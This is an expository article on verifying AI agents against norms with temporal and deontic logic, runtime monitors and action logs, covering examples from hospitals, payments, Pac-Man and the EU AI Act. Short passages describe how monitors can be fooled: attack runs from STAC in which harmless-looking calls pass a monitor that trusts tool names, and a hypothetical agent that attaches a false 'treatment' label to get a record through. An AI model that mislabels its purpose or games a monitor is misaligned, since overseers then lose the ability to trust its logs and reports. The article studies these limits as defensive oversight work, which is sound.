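# Checking AI agents against norms with formal logic and action logs

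## What is being checked, and against what?

AI agents are software systems that choose actions and carry them out. In most current agents, a large language model reads a task, calls an outside program, reads the result and chooses the next action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) lists software engineering, healthcare, customer service and autonomous driving among the fields where such agents already work and where a wrong action can have irreversible effects.

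Most of these fields had rules of conduct, such as who may read a medical record or who must approve a payment, long before they had agents. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, can be used to check a system against such rules. A person writes the rule, or norm, as a formula with an exact meaning, and a program works out whether the system, or a log of what it did (also called a trace), satisfies the formula. A norm states what an agent must, may or must not do.

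### The agent and its log

An agent's tools are the outside programs it can call. One tool might search a database, while another might send an email or transfer money. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking sequences of tool calls, dates this design to ReAct, which Yao and colleagues published in 2023. Each call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, and it returns a result. A hospital's agent might call a tool named "send record" with the arguments "patient P", "recipient C" and "purpose: treatment", and get back "delivered".

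The log holds these calls in order, together with the conversation around them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of entry: user messages, model messages, tool calls and tool results. Its method neither observes nor constrains the model's internal reasoning. A richer log can also hold timestamps, changes in workflow state, and tasks that the agent hands to other agents. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) presents a software design for monitoring agents that provides for all of these.

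Ferrando also distinguishes attempts from effects. If a gateway blocks an agent's request to send a file, the attempt still belongs in the audit history, even though the file was never sent. A log of requests alone is therefore enough to check a rule against requesting to send a file without approval, but not a rule against actually sending one without approval.

Some log entries are also better evidence than others. The result "delivered" comes from the mail system, while the model itself filled in the argument "purpose: treatment" when it made the call. Ferrando similarly points out that a model's statement that someone has approved an action is no evidence of approval.

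### A norm and a log

A small example shows where the difficulties lie. A hospital's agent may send a patient's record only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. This norm is adapted from *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011), which presents a way to check organisations' logs against privacy laws such as HIPAA, the United States law on health information. The log in this example is invented.

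1. The agent receives a request for a second opinion on patient P.
2. The agent reads P's record.
3. The agent sends the record to clinician C, with the label "purpose: treatment".
4. P consents to the sending.

Event 3 is a completed delivery, so we don't need to consider blocked attempts. We only need to establish whether the agent broke the norm when it sent the record.

### Three formal methods

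A model checker takes a mathematical description of a system, called a model, and searches every behaviour the model allows for one that breaks the formula. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes the question of whether the formula φ holds on all executions of the model 𝒮 as 𝒮 ⊨ φ. To use a model checker for the hospital, somebody would first have to describe the agent, the staff and the patients in enough detail. The checker would then report whether any sequence of events in that description contains a forbidden transmission.

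The search can take a lot of memory. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) cites a model of a domestic robot that needed about 10,000 megabytes for each safety property. The result also applies to the model, and the real program may behave slightly differently, as Leucker points out in *Teaching Runtime Verification*. For language-model agents, it is hard even to build a model to check. Bollig calls a system a black box when no reliable model of it exists and an observer can only watch its executions. An agent whose next step depends on everything in a long conversation comes close to that description.

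Theorem provers, such as Isabelle and Lean, are programs that work on arguments by finding or checking proofs of formal statements. The same survey describes how Mitsch and colleagues used the prover KeYmaera to show that a robot rover does not collide with stationary or moving obstacles. Such a proof can cover an unlimited number of situations if they satisfy its premises. In the hospital example, given the norm and the premises that C is not P's doctor and that P had not consented by event 3, a prover could derive that the agent broke the norm, but it could not determine whether C is P's doctor.

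Runtime verification examines one execution, either live or from its log. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), a report from a European research network, contrasts this with model checking, which examines all possible executions. In runtime verification, a program called a monitor reads the log event by event and reports whether a formula is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It can work without a model of the agent, so it is useful when the agent's internal workings are unknown. However, finding no violations in one run does not guarantee that the next will have none, and checking a finished log is too late to prevent anything recorded there.

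Kekatos and colleagues tested their software on recorded runs from STAC, a published collection of attacks on tool-using agents in which each call looks harmless by itself. They checked one run against a rule that requires an approval before any destructive action. The calls in that run were a database search, a read, a confirmation for deletion and a deletion. The software first translated the calls into the vocabulary of the rule. It dropped the search and the read, which the rule does not concern, and kept an approval followed by a destructive action. The monitor therefore raised no alarm. In another run the agent exported data with no approval anywhere in the log, and the monitor reported a violation.

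The monitor reported no violation in the four-call run, but that result deserves some suspicion. The run comes from a collection of attacks, and the software classified a tool call as "approval" by its name. The monitor applied the formula correctly to the events it received, but its verdict is right only if a person had agreed to the deletion.

Methods have varied with the kind of system. Among the robotics papers in the 2018 survey, 32 used model checking, while three used theorem proving and three used runtime monitoring. For language-model agents, Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce a rule, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task. They also give the lowest grade of certainty to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims.

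### Operators for the order of events

Many harmful actions look ordinary in isolation. In examples from Kekatos and colleagues, a transfer is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it. Formulas for such rules have to refer to earlier and later events, which temporal logic makes possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Prior developed its modern form from the early 1950s, largely to study free will and the open future. Computer scientists later adopted it to specify what programs do over time.

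A temporal formula is true or false at a particular event in the log. Prior wrote his four operators as G, F, H and P, but many computer scientists use boxes and diamonds, which is convenient here because P already names the patient. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements, and the last column applies each operator at event 3 of the hospital log.

| Operator | Read as | True at an event if | At event 3 |
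|---|---|---|---|
| □φ (G) | always | φ holds at this event and every later one | "□ no reading" holds so far; a longer log could change that |
| ◇φ (F) | eventually | φ holds at this event or a later one | "◇ consent" is true |
| ■φ (H) | always so far | φ holds at this event and every earlier one | "■ no consent" is true |
| ◆φ (P) | once in the past | φ holds at this event or an earlier one | "◆ consent" is false |
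| Xφ | next | φ holds at the next event | "X consent" is true |
| Yφ | previously | φ holds at the event just before | "Y reading" is true |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every event from this one up to that point | "no reading U consent" is true |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ holds now or held earlier, and φ has held at every event after that point | "no consent S request" is true |

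Some of these operators can be defined in terms of others. Saying that φ held at some point in the past is the same as saying that φ has not always been false, so ◆φ means the same as ¬■¬φ, where ¬ stands for "not". ◇ and □ are related in the same way for the future. Definitions differ on whether the past and future include the present event. Prior's operators refer to strictly earlier and strictly later times, while Bollig's include the present, as the table does. This matters when two things happen at once, such as when a consent and a sending have the same timestamp.

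"Since" is useful when a permission can lapse. If patients may withdraw their consent, the condition becomes "no withdrawal S consent", which means P consented at some point and has not withdrawn it since.

With these operators the deletion rule of Kekatos and colleagues takes one line:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Here ∀a means "for every a" and the arrow means "only if". At every point in the log, an action is destructive only if an approval for it has already appeared. The hospital norm, without the variables that would identify patients, messages and recipients, has the same shape:

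□ (send → ((doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ ◆ consent))

The sign ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Neither formula contains a symbol for "must" or "may". Deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has operators for both.

### A late consent, a missing fact and a label

The consent in the hospital log came too late. The norm requires "◆ consent" to be true when the record is sent, but it is false at event 3. It becomes true at event 4, when C already has the record. A program that only searched the log for a consent form would have found one and passed the agent.

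The sending was therefore permissible only if C is P's doctor and the purpose was treatment. The log doesn't record C's role. A request for a second opinion may suggest a clinician from outside the case, but that is a guess. Garg and colleagues treat a person's role as an objective matter that a program can look up, and a hospital would normally have a register of these roles. If the register shows that C is not P's doctor, the agent broke the norm whatever its purpose was.

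If C is P's doctor, compliance depends on the purpose of the disclosure, which the log records with the label "treatment". Garg and colleagues assume that senders give their messages machine-readable labels, so a program can confirm that the label is there. They leave it to a human to judge whether a given purpose, such as getting a second opinion, counts as treatment. Both checks take the label as given, but the agent supplied it, so neither check shows that the agent sent the record for the purpose it named.

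The hospital norm combines two kinds of requirement, conduct rules and purpose restrictions. Whether an agent has broken a conduct rule depends only on what it did, when, and in what circumstances. Examples are "send no record without earlier consent" and "send records only to the patient's doctor". A purpose restriction, such as "send records only for treatment", allows or forbids an action according to what the agent does it for.

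Two runs could leave the same four log entries. In one, the agent sends the record to obtain a second opinion. In the other, it sends the record to help C recruit patients for a drug trial, and attaches the label because messages with that label get through. The agent respects the purpose restriction in the first run and breaks it in the second, but a monitor that reads only the log must return the same verdict on both. A log can also omit a fact needed to check a conduct rule, as this one omits C's role, but the hospital can fix that by recording the fact. It is much less clear what the hospital could record to capture a purpose, other than another statement by the agent.

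Two questions follow. The first is which norms a monitor can conclusively check from the recorded events when some facts are missing and the log may end before the matter is over. The second is whether the pattern of an agent's actions, or the reasons it gives for them, can ever establish the purpose of an action.

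## How can a norm be written as a formula?

The temporal formula for the hospital norm separates logs in which the agent follows the norm from logs in which it breaks it. Many rule books also include rules for what an agent must do after a breach and for which rule takes priority when two conflict. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if the cabinet isn't full, the agent ought to place an order next. The duty to order is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect when someone has broken another obligation.

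The best-known system of deontic logic copes well with simple duties but breaks down on contrary-to-duty obligations.

### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. Oφ means "it ought to be that φ". Using the same operator, φ is forbidden if O¬φ is true and permitted if O¬φ is false. Logicians often write F for "forbidden" and P for "permitted", but Prior's temporal operators already use those letters, so both notions are written with O here.

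The usual way to give O a meaning is to imagine a set of ideal worlds, in which everything is as it ought to be. Oφ is true if φ holds in all of them. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, list the principles that make up the system:

- O(φ → ψ) → (Oφ → Oψ). If it ought to be that φ brings ψ with it, and φ ought to be the case, then ψ ought to be the case.
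- Oφ → ¬O¬φ. Obligations do not conflict. Logicians call this axiom D, and it amounts to assuming that there is at least one ideal world.
- If φ is a theorem of logic, then so is Oφ.

Together these imply that an obligation extends to its logical consequences. If φ logically implies ψ, then Oφ implies Oψ.

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations that has four lines. Working with Christoph Benzmüller, Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, built a version of it from the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Slightly simplified, with c for "the system complies" and r for "the provider reports the system to the authorities as non-compliant", it runs as follows:

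1. The system ought to comply: Oc
2. If the system does not comply, the provider ought to report it: ¬c → Or
3. It ought to be that if the system complies, the provider does not report it: O(c → ¬r)
4. The system does not comply: ¬c

These lines are consistent in English, and the provider ought to report, but in standard deontic logic they contradict each other. Lines 2 and 4 give Or, the duty to report. By the first principle above, line 3 gives Oc → O¬r, and with line 1 this gives O¬r, a duty not to report. Axiom D rules out having both duties. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could derive any duty from these four lines.

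Moving the O does not solve the problem. Suppose we write the duty to report as O(¬c → r), in the same style as line 3. This removes the contradiction, but the formula no longer expresses the duty we meant. The system complies in every ideal world, so "if it does not comply, the provider reports it" is true there only because the condition is never met. "If it does not comply, the provider destroys the evidence" is true there for the same reason. We also can't derive Or from this version, so it gives the provider of a faulty system no duty to report it. If we instead change line 3 to c → O¬r, it is true merely because c is false, and would be true with any other duty after the arrow.

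The problem arises because standard deontic logic evaluates every duty in ideal worlds, while the duty to report concerns the best thing to do in a world that is already less than ideal. Hatschka and colleagues discuss a shorter example of the same problem, in which a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, which contradicts the ban. The rules also allow a fence by the sea, but standard deontic logic cannot treat this as an exception.

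Many later systems therefore use conditional obligations, written O(r | ¬c) and read as "r is obligatory given that c is false". Lawniczak used the theorem prover Isabelle to encode the reporting example in one such logic, developed by Carmo and Jones. A search program found a situation that satisfies all four lines, so they are consistent in that logic, and the prover derived the duty to report.

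### The dispute over temporal logic

Log monitors usually work with temporal formulas, so it would be convenient if temporal logic could express norms without any deontic operators. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that it might not be suitable. His example is an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three provisions:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
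- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information excuses its collection, but the company still never had permission to collect it. Without that permission, the company had no right to collect the medical information either, and nothing excuses that violation. Governatori described the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, and all of them considered the collection of medical information illegal.

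To write the act in temporal logic, Governatori needed counterparts for "forbidden" and "permitted". A prohibition applies at every moment, so he wrote it as □¬φ, "never φ". In deontic logic, φ is permitted when there is no obligation to the contrary. If □ stands for obligation, the same definition turns "permitted" into ◇, "eventually". He also defined a connective for compensation: φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some point and ψ holds then or later. The act became four formulas:

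- N1: ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- N2: order → ◇personal
- N3: □¬personal → □¬medical
- N4: ◇personal → ◇medical

The company's conduct satisfies all of them. N1 is true because the destruction followed the illegal collection, and N2 is true because there was never a court order. N3 is true because it restricts only those who never collect personal information, and the company did collect it. N4 is true because the company collected both. A checker using these formulas would pass conduct that the lawyers had unanimously condemned.

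Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in these particular formulas. Governatori had read "obligatory" as "always true" and "permitted" as "eventually true", and neither reading is right. Under N2, for instance, a company that obtained a court order and then decided not to collect anything would break the act. They wrote formulas that sort the possible runs of events directly:

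| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | □(order ∨ (¬order ∧ ¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant (every breach has been made good) | ◇(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ □((¬order ∧ personal) → ◇destroy) ∧ □(¬order → ¬medical) |
| In violation | ◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy))) |

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes. The company's run is in violation because at one moment the company collected medical information without an order.

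This reply settles the narrower question of whether temporal logic can express which runs comply with the act. It can, and a monitor needs nothing more to judge a finished log. Governatori had claimed only that one particular formalisation fails. He had also anticipated such a reply and thought it missed the point, because people must work out which runs are legal before they can write the formulas.

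That objection has some merit. The act makes the medical rule depend on a permission, but the formulas in the table contain no permission. Alechina and colleagues worked out themselves that only a court order gives this permission, so they wrote "order" instead. If the legislature later also allowed collection with the person's consent, somebody would have to find and rewrite every formula that relies on this reasoning, whereas in a logic with permissions they would add one rule.

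Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to automate the reasoning with an algorithm that derives temporal formulas from a set of norms. The algorithm handled conflicts between norms, but it needs a lot of computation and has to run again whenever the norms change. Its formulas also failed to produce the behaviour that a contrary-to-duty obligation required in a simple computer game. The player is a merchant who must stay out of dangerous areas and, if attacked in one, must hand over his goods.

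### Rules that other rules override

Neufeld's alternative is defeasible deontic logic, in which a conclusion can be withdrawn when new information comes in. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, illustrates the need for it with traffic law. Drivers may not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right if it is safe. These two norms meet only because turning right counts as proceeding, so the rule book needs that definition as well. The logic has three kinds of rule:

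- A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. Turning right always counts as proceeding.
- A defeasible rule (⇒) holds unless something overrides it. At a red light, a driver normally must not proceed.
- A defeater (⇝) blocks a conclusion without establishing the opposite. It can express a permission, by blocking the conclusion that an action is forbidden.

A priority order settles which of two conflicting rules wins.

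Neufeld built this logic into a program called the normative supervisor, which watches over reinforcement-learning agents. Such agents learn from rewards which action is worth most in each situation. Many of the tests use Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special "power pellet", the player can eat the ghosts too, for extra points. One of Neufeld's norms forbids this. At every step of the game, the supervisor does the following:

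1. It translates the current state into facts, such as where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and whether the ghosts are edible.
2. It translates the norms into rules. "Eat no ghost" becomes a defeasible rule, ⇒ O¬eat. Further rules link eating to the moves in the game, so that moving north counts as eating a ghost if an edible ghost is within reach to the north. Others record that Pac-Man can make only one move at a time. The facts, the rules and their priorities together form a theory.
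3. It passes the theory to a theorem prover, SPINdle. If there is an edible ghost to the north, SPINdle derives O¬north.
4. It removes the forbidden moves from the list of options, and the agent takes the most valuable move that remains.

Sometimes no compliant move remains. Pac-Man may be in a corridor with an edible ghost on either side, so that even standing still could lead to eating one. The supervisor then scores each move by how many rules it would keep and how many it would break, and offers the least bad option. A slower version of the program adds each possible move to the theory in turn and counts the obligations it would leave unfulfilled. Neufeld proves that this version always picks the moves with the fewest violations. Under this version, the merchant also behaved correctly, crossing a dangerous area when there was no other way, giving up his goods when attacked, and taking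 the safe route once he had a choice.

Neufeld's two studies together allow a comparison on a small maze with one ghost, across 1,000 test games for each setting. The comparison includes the supervisor and agents that Neufeld trained with a penalty for each forbidden action, using SPINdle to determine when the penalty applied.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
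| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Supervisor only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Penalties in training only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Penalties and supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

When used alone, the supervisor enforced the norm perfectly, but the agent became much worse at the game because the supervisor intervenes only when a forbidden move is imminent, so the agent never learns to plan around the norm. Neufeld compares this to a car that is told only at the boundary of private land that it may not drive through, when it could have chosen another route at the start. Penalties do teach the agent to plan, but they don't guarantee compliance. They also work badly with contrary-to-duty obligations. If the agent's first duty is to take one action, every alternative is forbidden, and the second-best action gets the same penalty as the worst.

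In a larger maze with two ghosts, supervised agents still won about nine games in ten and ate between 0.02 and 0.043 ghosts per game, depending on their training. Neufeld checked the program's reports and found that all of these violations occurred in positions with no compliant move.

A milder version of the norm protects only the blue ghost. Under this version, Pac-Man ate one blue ghost in 100 games, although the supervisor had detected no forbidden action. Pac-Man and the ghost had moved onto a power pellet at the same moment, and the ghost became edible just as they met. The supervisor evaluates an action by its foreseeable result, whereas a log would have recorded that the ghost was eaten. Neufeld added a rule to keep Pac-Man away from such spots. Pac-Man then ate no blue ghosts in another 100 games, but won 87 of them instead of 94.

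Neufeld's way of ranking violations is rather makeshift. Neufeld protected the blue ghost more than the orange one by adding a second norm against eating the blue ghost, so that eating it broke two rules. Hatschka and colleagues give each norm an explicit level of importance and a weight. Their solver looks for the outcome with the least serious violations, considering the most important level first. They also used it to filter Pac-Man's moves, and report comparable performance.

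All of these programs keep the norms apart from the rewards that define the agent's task. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) does the same, on the grounds that a reward for finishing a task quickly is easy to design, but one that balances obligations and permissions is hard. With separate norms, a checker can also judge actions that the agent has already taken. Neufeld defines a run as compliant if no single step in it violates the norms, so a checker could apply the same reasoning to a log. However, contrary-to-duty obligations come up in a log only if the agent has broken some other duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* therefore forces the agent into a breach and checks its obligations from there.

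Neufeld mostly leaves out time. The norms cover what must hold whenever some condition is met, but they don't cover duties with deadlines, which are common in rules for organisations.

### Deontic rules for language-model agents

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticRei, a program that applies deontic rules to language-model agents. AgenticRei intercepts each tool call, and each message to another agent, before it takes effect. It extracts the actor, the action and its target from the call. A reasoning engine, rather than the language model, then compares these with the policy and permits or prohibits the action. If no rule permits the action, the engine denies it by default.

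A policy can contain five kinds of element:

| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allows an action | Any agent may read a public document |
| Prohibition | Forbids an action | No agent may delete a user record |
| Obligation | Attaches a duty to a permitted action | An agent that installs software must notify the head of information security |
| Dispensation | Releases an agent from an obligation | No report is due on payments to certain exempt parties |
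| Priority | Settles which of two rules wins | An approved export overrides a general ban on exports |

The policy can also use a hierarchy of categories. A ban on reading protected health information automatically covers genetic test results if the hierarchy lists them as health information.

The most elaborate example combines all five elements in a policy for an agent that makes payments. A prohibition stops the agent from executing high-value payments on its own. A permission lets it execute a payment if it presents an approval from the treasury authority named in the policy. This permission comes with an obligation to file a currency transaction report, which United States law requires, within 15 days. A dispensation waives the report if the other party is exempt under banking rules. Two priorities rank the permission above the prohibition and the dispensation above the obligation.

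Suppose the agent requests a high-value payment. Without an approval, only the prohibition applies, and AgenticRei blocks the payment. With an approval from the right authority, both the prohibition and the permission apply, but the permission takes precedence and the payment goes through. AgenticRei then registers the duty to file a report and adds a reminder to the result that the agent receives. If the other party is exempt, the payment goes through and no report is due. The policy is an illustration and would need more work before use. For example, it contains no permission for ordinary payments, so the default would block those too unless they had treasury approval.

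AgenticRei can reliably block a payment, but it cannot make the agent file the report. It tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. Checking whether the agent met its obligation then depends on the log, and Joshi and colleagues have not yet settled what should count as evidence. They suggest signed receipts from the report's recipient.

The evaluation is thin, consisting of five worked policies and a preliminary speed test on one machine, in which each decision took less than 10 milliseconds. Joshi and colleagues did not measure how often agents break the rules with and without AgenticRei, or how often its decisions are wrong. The prototype only simulates verifying approvals, and they are still connecting it to the software that runs agents in production. They argue that widely used policy languages, such as Rego and Cedar, have no construct for obligations. But they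 acknowledge that a policy writer can work around this with a separate rule that checks for the required event, so part of the benefit is that deontic policies are easier to write and audit.

### What a real statute demands

The examples so far are small, and several are invented. The European AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is a much harder test. Lawniczak read it several times to catalogue the kinds of statement that a formal version would have to express:

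| Kind of statement | Example from the Act | Candidate logic |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation, prohibition, permission | "shall", "shall not", "may" | Standard deontic logic |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system (Article 20) | Logics of conditional obligation |
| Duty of a particular agent | Providers must have a quality management system (Article 16) | Logics of agency, with an operator for "sees to it that" |
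| Belief | A provider "has reason to consider" that a system does not conform (Article 20) | Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief |
| Time | Importers must check a system before placing it on the market (Article 23) | Temporal logic |
| Exception | Police may not use real-time biometric identification in public, except for listed objectives (Article 5) | Logics in which new information can overturn a conclusion |
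| Vagueness | "to the extent to which" (Article 7) | Fuzzy logic, which has degrees of truth |

A single sentence of the Act often combines several of these. Under Article 20, a provider must act when it considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform. The four-line puzzle above made the duty depend on whether the system actually complies. That is simpler, but it differs from the Act because a provider can be mistaken. Under Article 36, a breach by one party creates a duty for another. If an organisation that certifies AI systems no longer meets the requirements that apply to it, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation.

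Lawniczak's experiments in Isabelle covered only part of the list. Simple obligations and selected contrary-to-duty obligations worked well, but duties of particular agents caused more problems. For one logic that combines time, obligation and agency, the search program could not find a model, so the logic's consistency remains unconfirmed. Two attempts to add agents to the logic of Carmo and Jones yielded only models with at most two possible worlds, and one of them also handled contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Beliefs, time, exceptions and vagueness are still to be tested.

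One of the successful cases was Article 5, which prohibits certain AI practices. It bans, for example, the use of subliminal or manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The Isabelle version encodes three prohibitions, each of which depends on a predicate for the system's purpose. Given the facts about an example system, the prover correctly derived that it is prohibited. When some of those facts were missing, the search program found a counterexample.

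The encoding leaves out the words "or the effect", so it would miss a system that distorts behaviour without being meant to. This omission matters because investigators can look for an effect in the world, while the prover relies on the purpose it is given as input, just as the hospital's monitor relied on the label "treatment".

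## Which norms can a log decide?

A log may not be enough to decide whether an agent complied with a norm, even when the norm has an exact formula. Every log ends at some point, possibly while a duty is still open, and omits some of the facts that norms depend on. In the hospital log, for example, no entry gives clinician C's role, and the agent could still send another record after event 4.

### Three verdicts for an unfinished log

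Temporal logic usually describes runs that never end, but a monitor has only the beginning of a run, which computer scientists call a prefix. For this reason, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave a formula one of three verdicts on a prefix:

- It is satisfied if it comes out true on every possible continuation.
- It is violated if it comes out true on none of them.
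- It is undecided if it comes out true on some continuations and false on others.

The rule that an agent may not read a record until the patient consents, written ¬read U consent, is undecided until one of those two events occurs. It is satisfied if the consent comes first, whatever the agent does later, and violated if the reading comes first. The hospital's agent read P's record at event 2, so a monitor for this rule would report a violation there, and the consent at event 4 would not change it. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a rule is settled or a violation may still come. Their method turns a formula into a small state machine that reports a verdict at the earliest event that decides the rule.

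Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that "undecided" is the absence of a verdict, not a third truth value. The statement "at some point the agent is busy, or at some point it is not busy" is true of every run, so a monitor can report it as satisfied before the first event, even though each half is still undecided. In the statement "at some point the agent files a report, or at some point it is not busy", both halves are also undecided, but so is the whole. No method that uses only the verdicts on the two halves can get both cases right. An auditor who checks the clauses of a norm separately and then combines the verdicts may therefore miss a conclusion that the whole norm supports.

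### Breaches that show and breaches that don't

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. If an agent breaks it, the breach becomes final at a particular event, so a finite log can show the breach. A co-safety property requires that some good thing happens at least once, so a finite log can show that the agent has fulfilled it. Many norms are neither safety nor co-safety properties.

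| Norm | Formula | What a finite log can show |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion without earlier approval | □(delete → ◆approved) | A breach |
| The agent files a report at some point | ◇report | Fulfilment |
| No reading until the patient consents | ¬read U consent | Fulfilment, or a breach by reading too early |
| No deletions, and a report at some point | □¬delete ∧ ◇report | A breach by deletion |
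| Every request gets an answer eventually | □(request → ◇answer) | Neither |
| Every request gets an answer within 30 days | □(request → ◇≤30 answer) | A breach |

For a typical safety property, a monitor can establish that a running agent has not committed a breach so far, but no finite log can prove that the agent will keep complying. The hospital norm is such a property. Its formula refers only to the sending and to earlier events, so a monitor that has the facts can detect any breach at the moment of sending.

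The fourth norm in the table is neither a safety nor a co-safety property. An agent can break it by never filing a report, but no finite log can prove that a report will never come. Nor can a finite log prove that the agent has kept the norm, because a later deletion is always possible. The norm is still worth monitoring because a deletion would prove a violation. Bauer and colleagues show that the properties worth monitoring in this sense go beyond safety and co-safety. They use the term "ugly prefix" for a log that can't lead to a verdict, whatever events follow.

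For the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, every log is ugly, including an empty one. If an agent has answered 999 of 1,000 requests, the log doesn't show a breach, because the agent may still answer the last one. If it has answered all 1,000, the log doesn't show compliance either, because the agent may ignore the next request. More events never settle the question, because the agent could always go on to answer every request or to leave one unanswered forever.

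Such a rule is called a liveness property, which means that any finite log can still continue in a way that satisfies it. A classic theorem, which Amjad and colleagues prove in a new way, states that every temporal property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. The fourth norm in the table combines the safety property "no deletions" with the liveness property "a report at some point". If a monitor has all the facts so far and still can't reach a verdict on an agent's misconduct, the liveness part of the norm is the reason.

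Adding a deadline to a rule about answering requests lets a log show that an agent broke it. Suppose the agent must answer within 30 days. If a request from day 3 has no answer by the end of day 33, the agent has broken the rule, even if it answers later. The log must show that day 33 has passed, so it needs timestamps and some entry or clock signal after the deadline. Adding a deadline also changes the norm, because an answer on day 40 would satisfy the original rule but break the new one. Someone with the authority to set the deadline therefore has to choose it.

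Another option is to treat the log as complete. Some temporal logics are designed for finished runs, on which every formula is either true or false. Amjad and colleagues consider these logics unsuitable for monitoring, where the system keeps running after observation stops. An agent's session does sometimes end for good, and any request still unanswered at that point has been ignored. But we can only conclude this if we know that nobody will restart the agent and that no other agent will take over its requests.

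Some monitors divide "undecided" further. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, distinguish a system that will possibly violate the property from one that will possibly conform to it. Under this scheme, as *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes, a safety property is "presumably true" until it is broken, and a co-safety property is "presumably false" until it is fulfilled. These verdicts could help an auditor choose which open cases to look at first, but later events can overturn them.

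### Norms that compare several runs

The norms so far can be checked by classifying each run as good or bad on its own, but some important norms cannot be expressed that way. Suppose an agent screens job applications, one per run, and must not treat applicants differently because of their sex. It rejects a woman with six years of experience in one run and accepts a man with an otherwise identical application in another. Neither log shows anything forbidden by itself, but the two runs together break the rule.

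With π and π′ standing for any two runs, the rule is:

∀π ∀π′ (same(π, π′) → (accepted(π) ↔ accepted(π′)))

Here same(π, π′) means that the two applications differ at most in the applicant's sex, and the double arrow means that both applicants are accepted or neither is. A requirement like this on a set of runs is called a hyperproperty.

No formula about single runs can distinguish fair agents from an unfair one that rejects the woman and accepts the man. An agent that rejects both applicants is fair, so the formula must pass the run in which it rejects the woman. An agent that accepts both is also fair, so the formula must pass the run in which it accepts the man. The formula therefore passes both runs of the unfair agent.

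A monitor needs at least two logs to check this rule. One pair can be enough to prove a breach, but a thousand matching pairs do not prove that the agent would treat the next pair alike. Real applicants rarely differ in only one respect, so an auditor may have to create the second run by submitting the same application under another name. This means experimenting on the agent as well as reading its logs.

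An agent based on a language model can give the same application different answers on two occasions, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. A single mismatched pair breaks the rule as written, but it is weak evidence of discrimination. An auditor would do better to submit each version many times and compare the acceptance rates.

### Facts missing from the log

A monitor may also lack information about the past. Garg and colleagues represent a log as a three-valued structure, which gives every basic statement, such as "C is P's doctor at event 3", the value true, false or unknown. When new information arrives, an unknown statement can become true or false, but a known one keeps its value.

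They list four reasons why a statement may be unknown:

- **Subjective gaps.** The statement needs human judgement. HIPAA, for example, lets a hospital give information about a patient to the police if it believes that the patient's death was suspicious.
- **Future gaps.** The statement concerns something that has not happened yet, such as a reply that is due next week.
- **Spatial gaps.** Another system holds the information. A hospital may keep its message log and its register of staff roles in different places.
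- **Past gaps.** The log may lack entire moments, such as a consent that the patient gave before logging began.

A program can look up or calculate whether an objective predicate, such as "sends" or "is in the role of", is true. Terms such as "believes" are subjective predicates, whose truth a program cannot read from the log. In their version of the 30-day rule, whether a reply was "feasible" is subjective, and so is whether a message contains the requested information, because the message may be ordinary prose.

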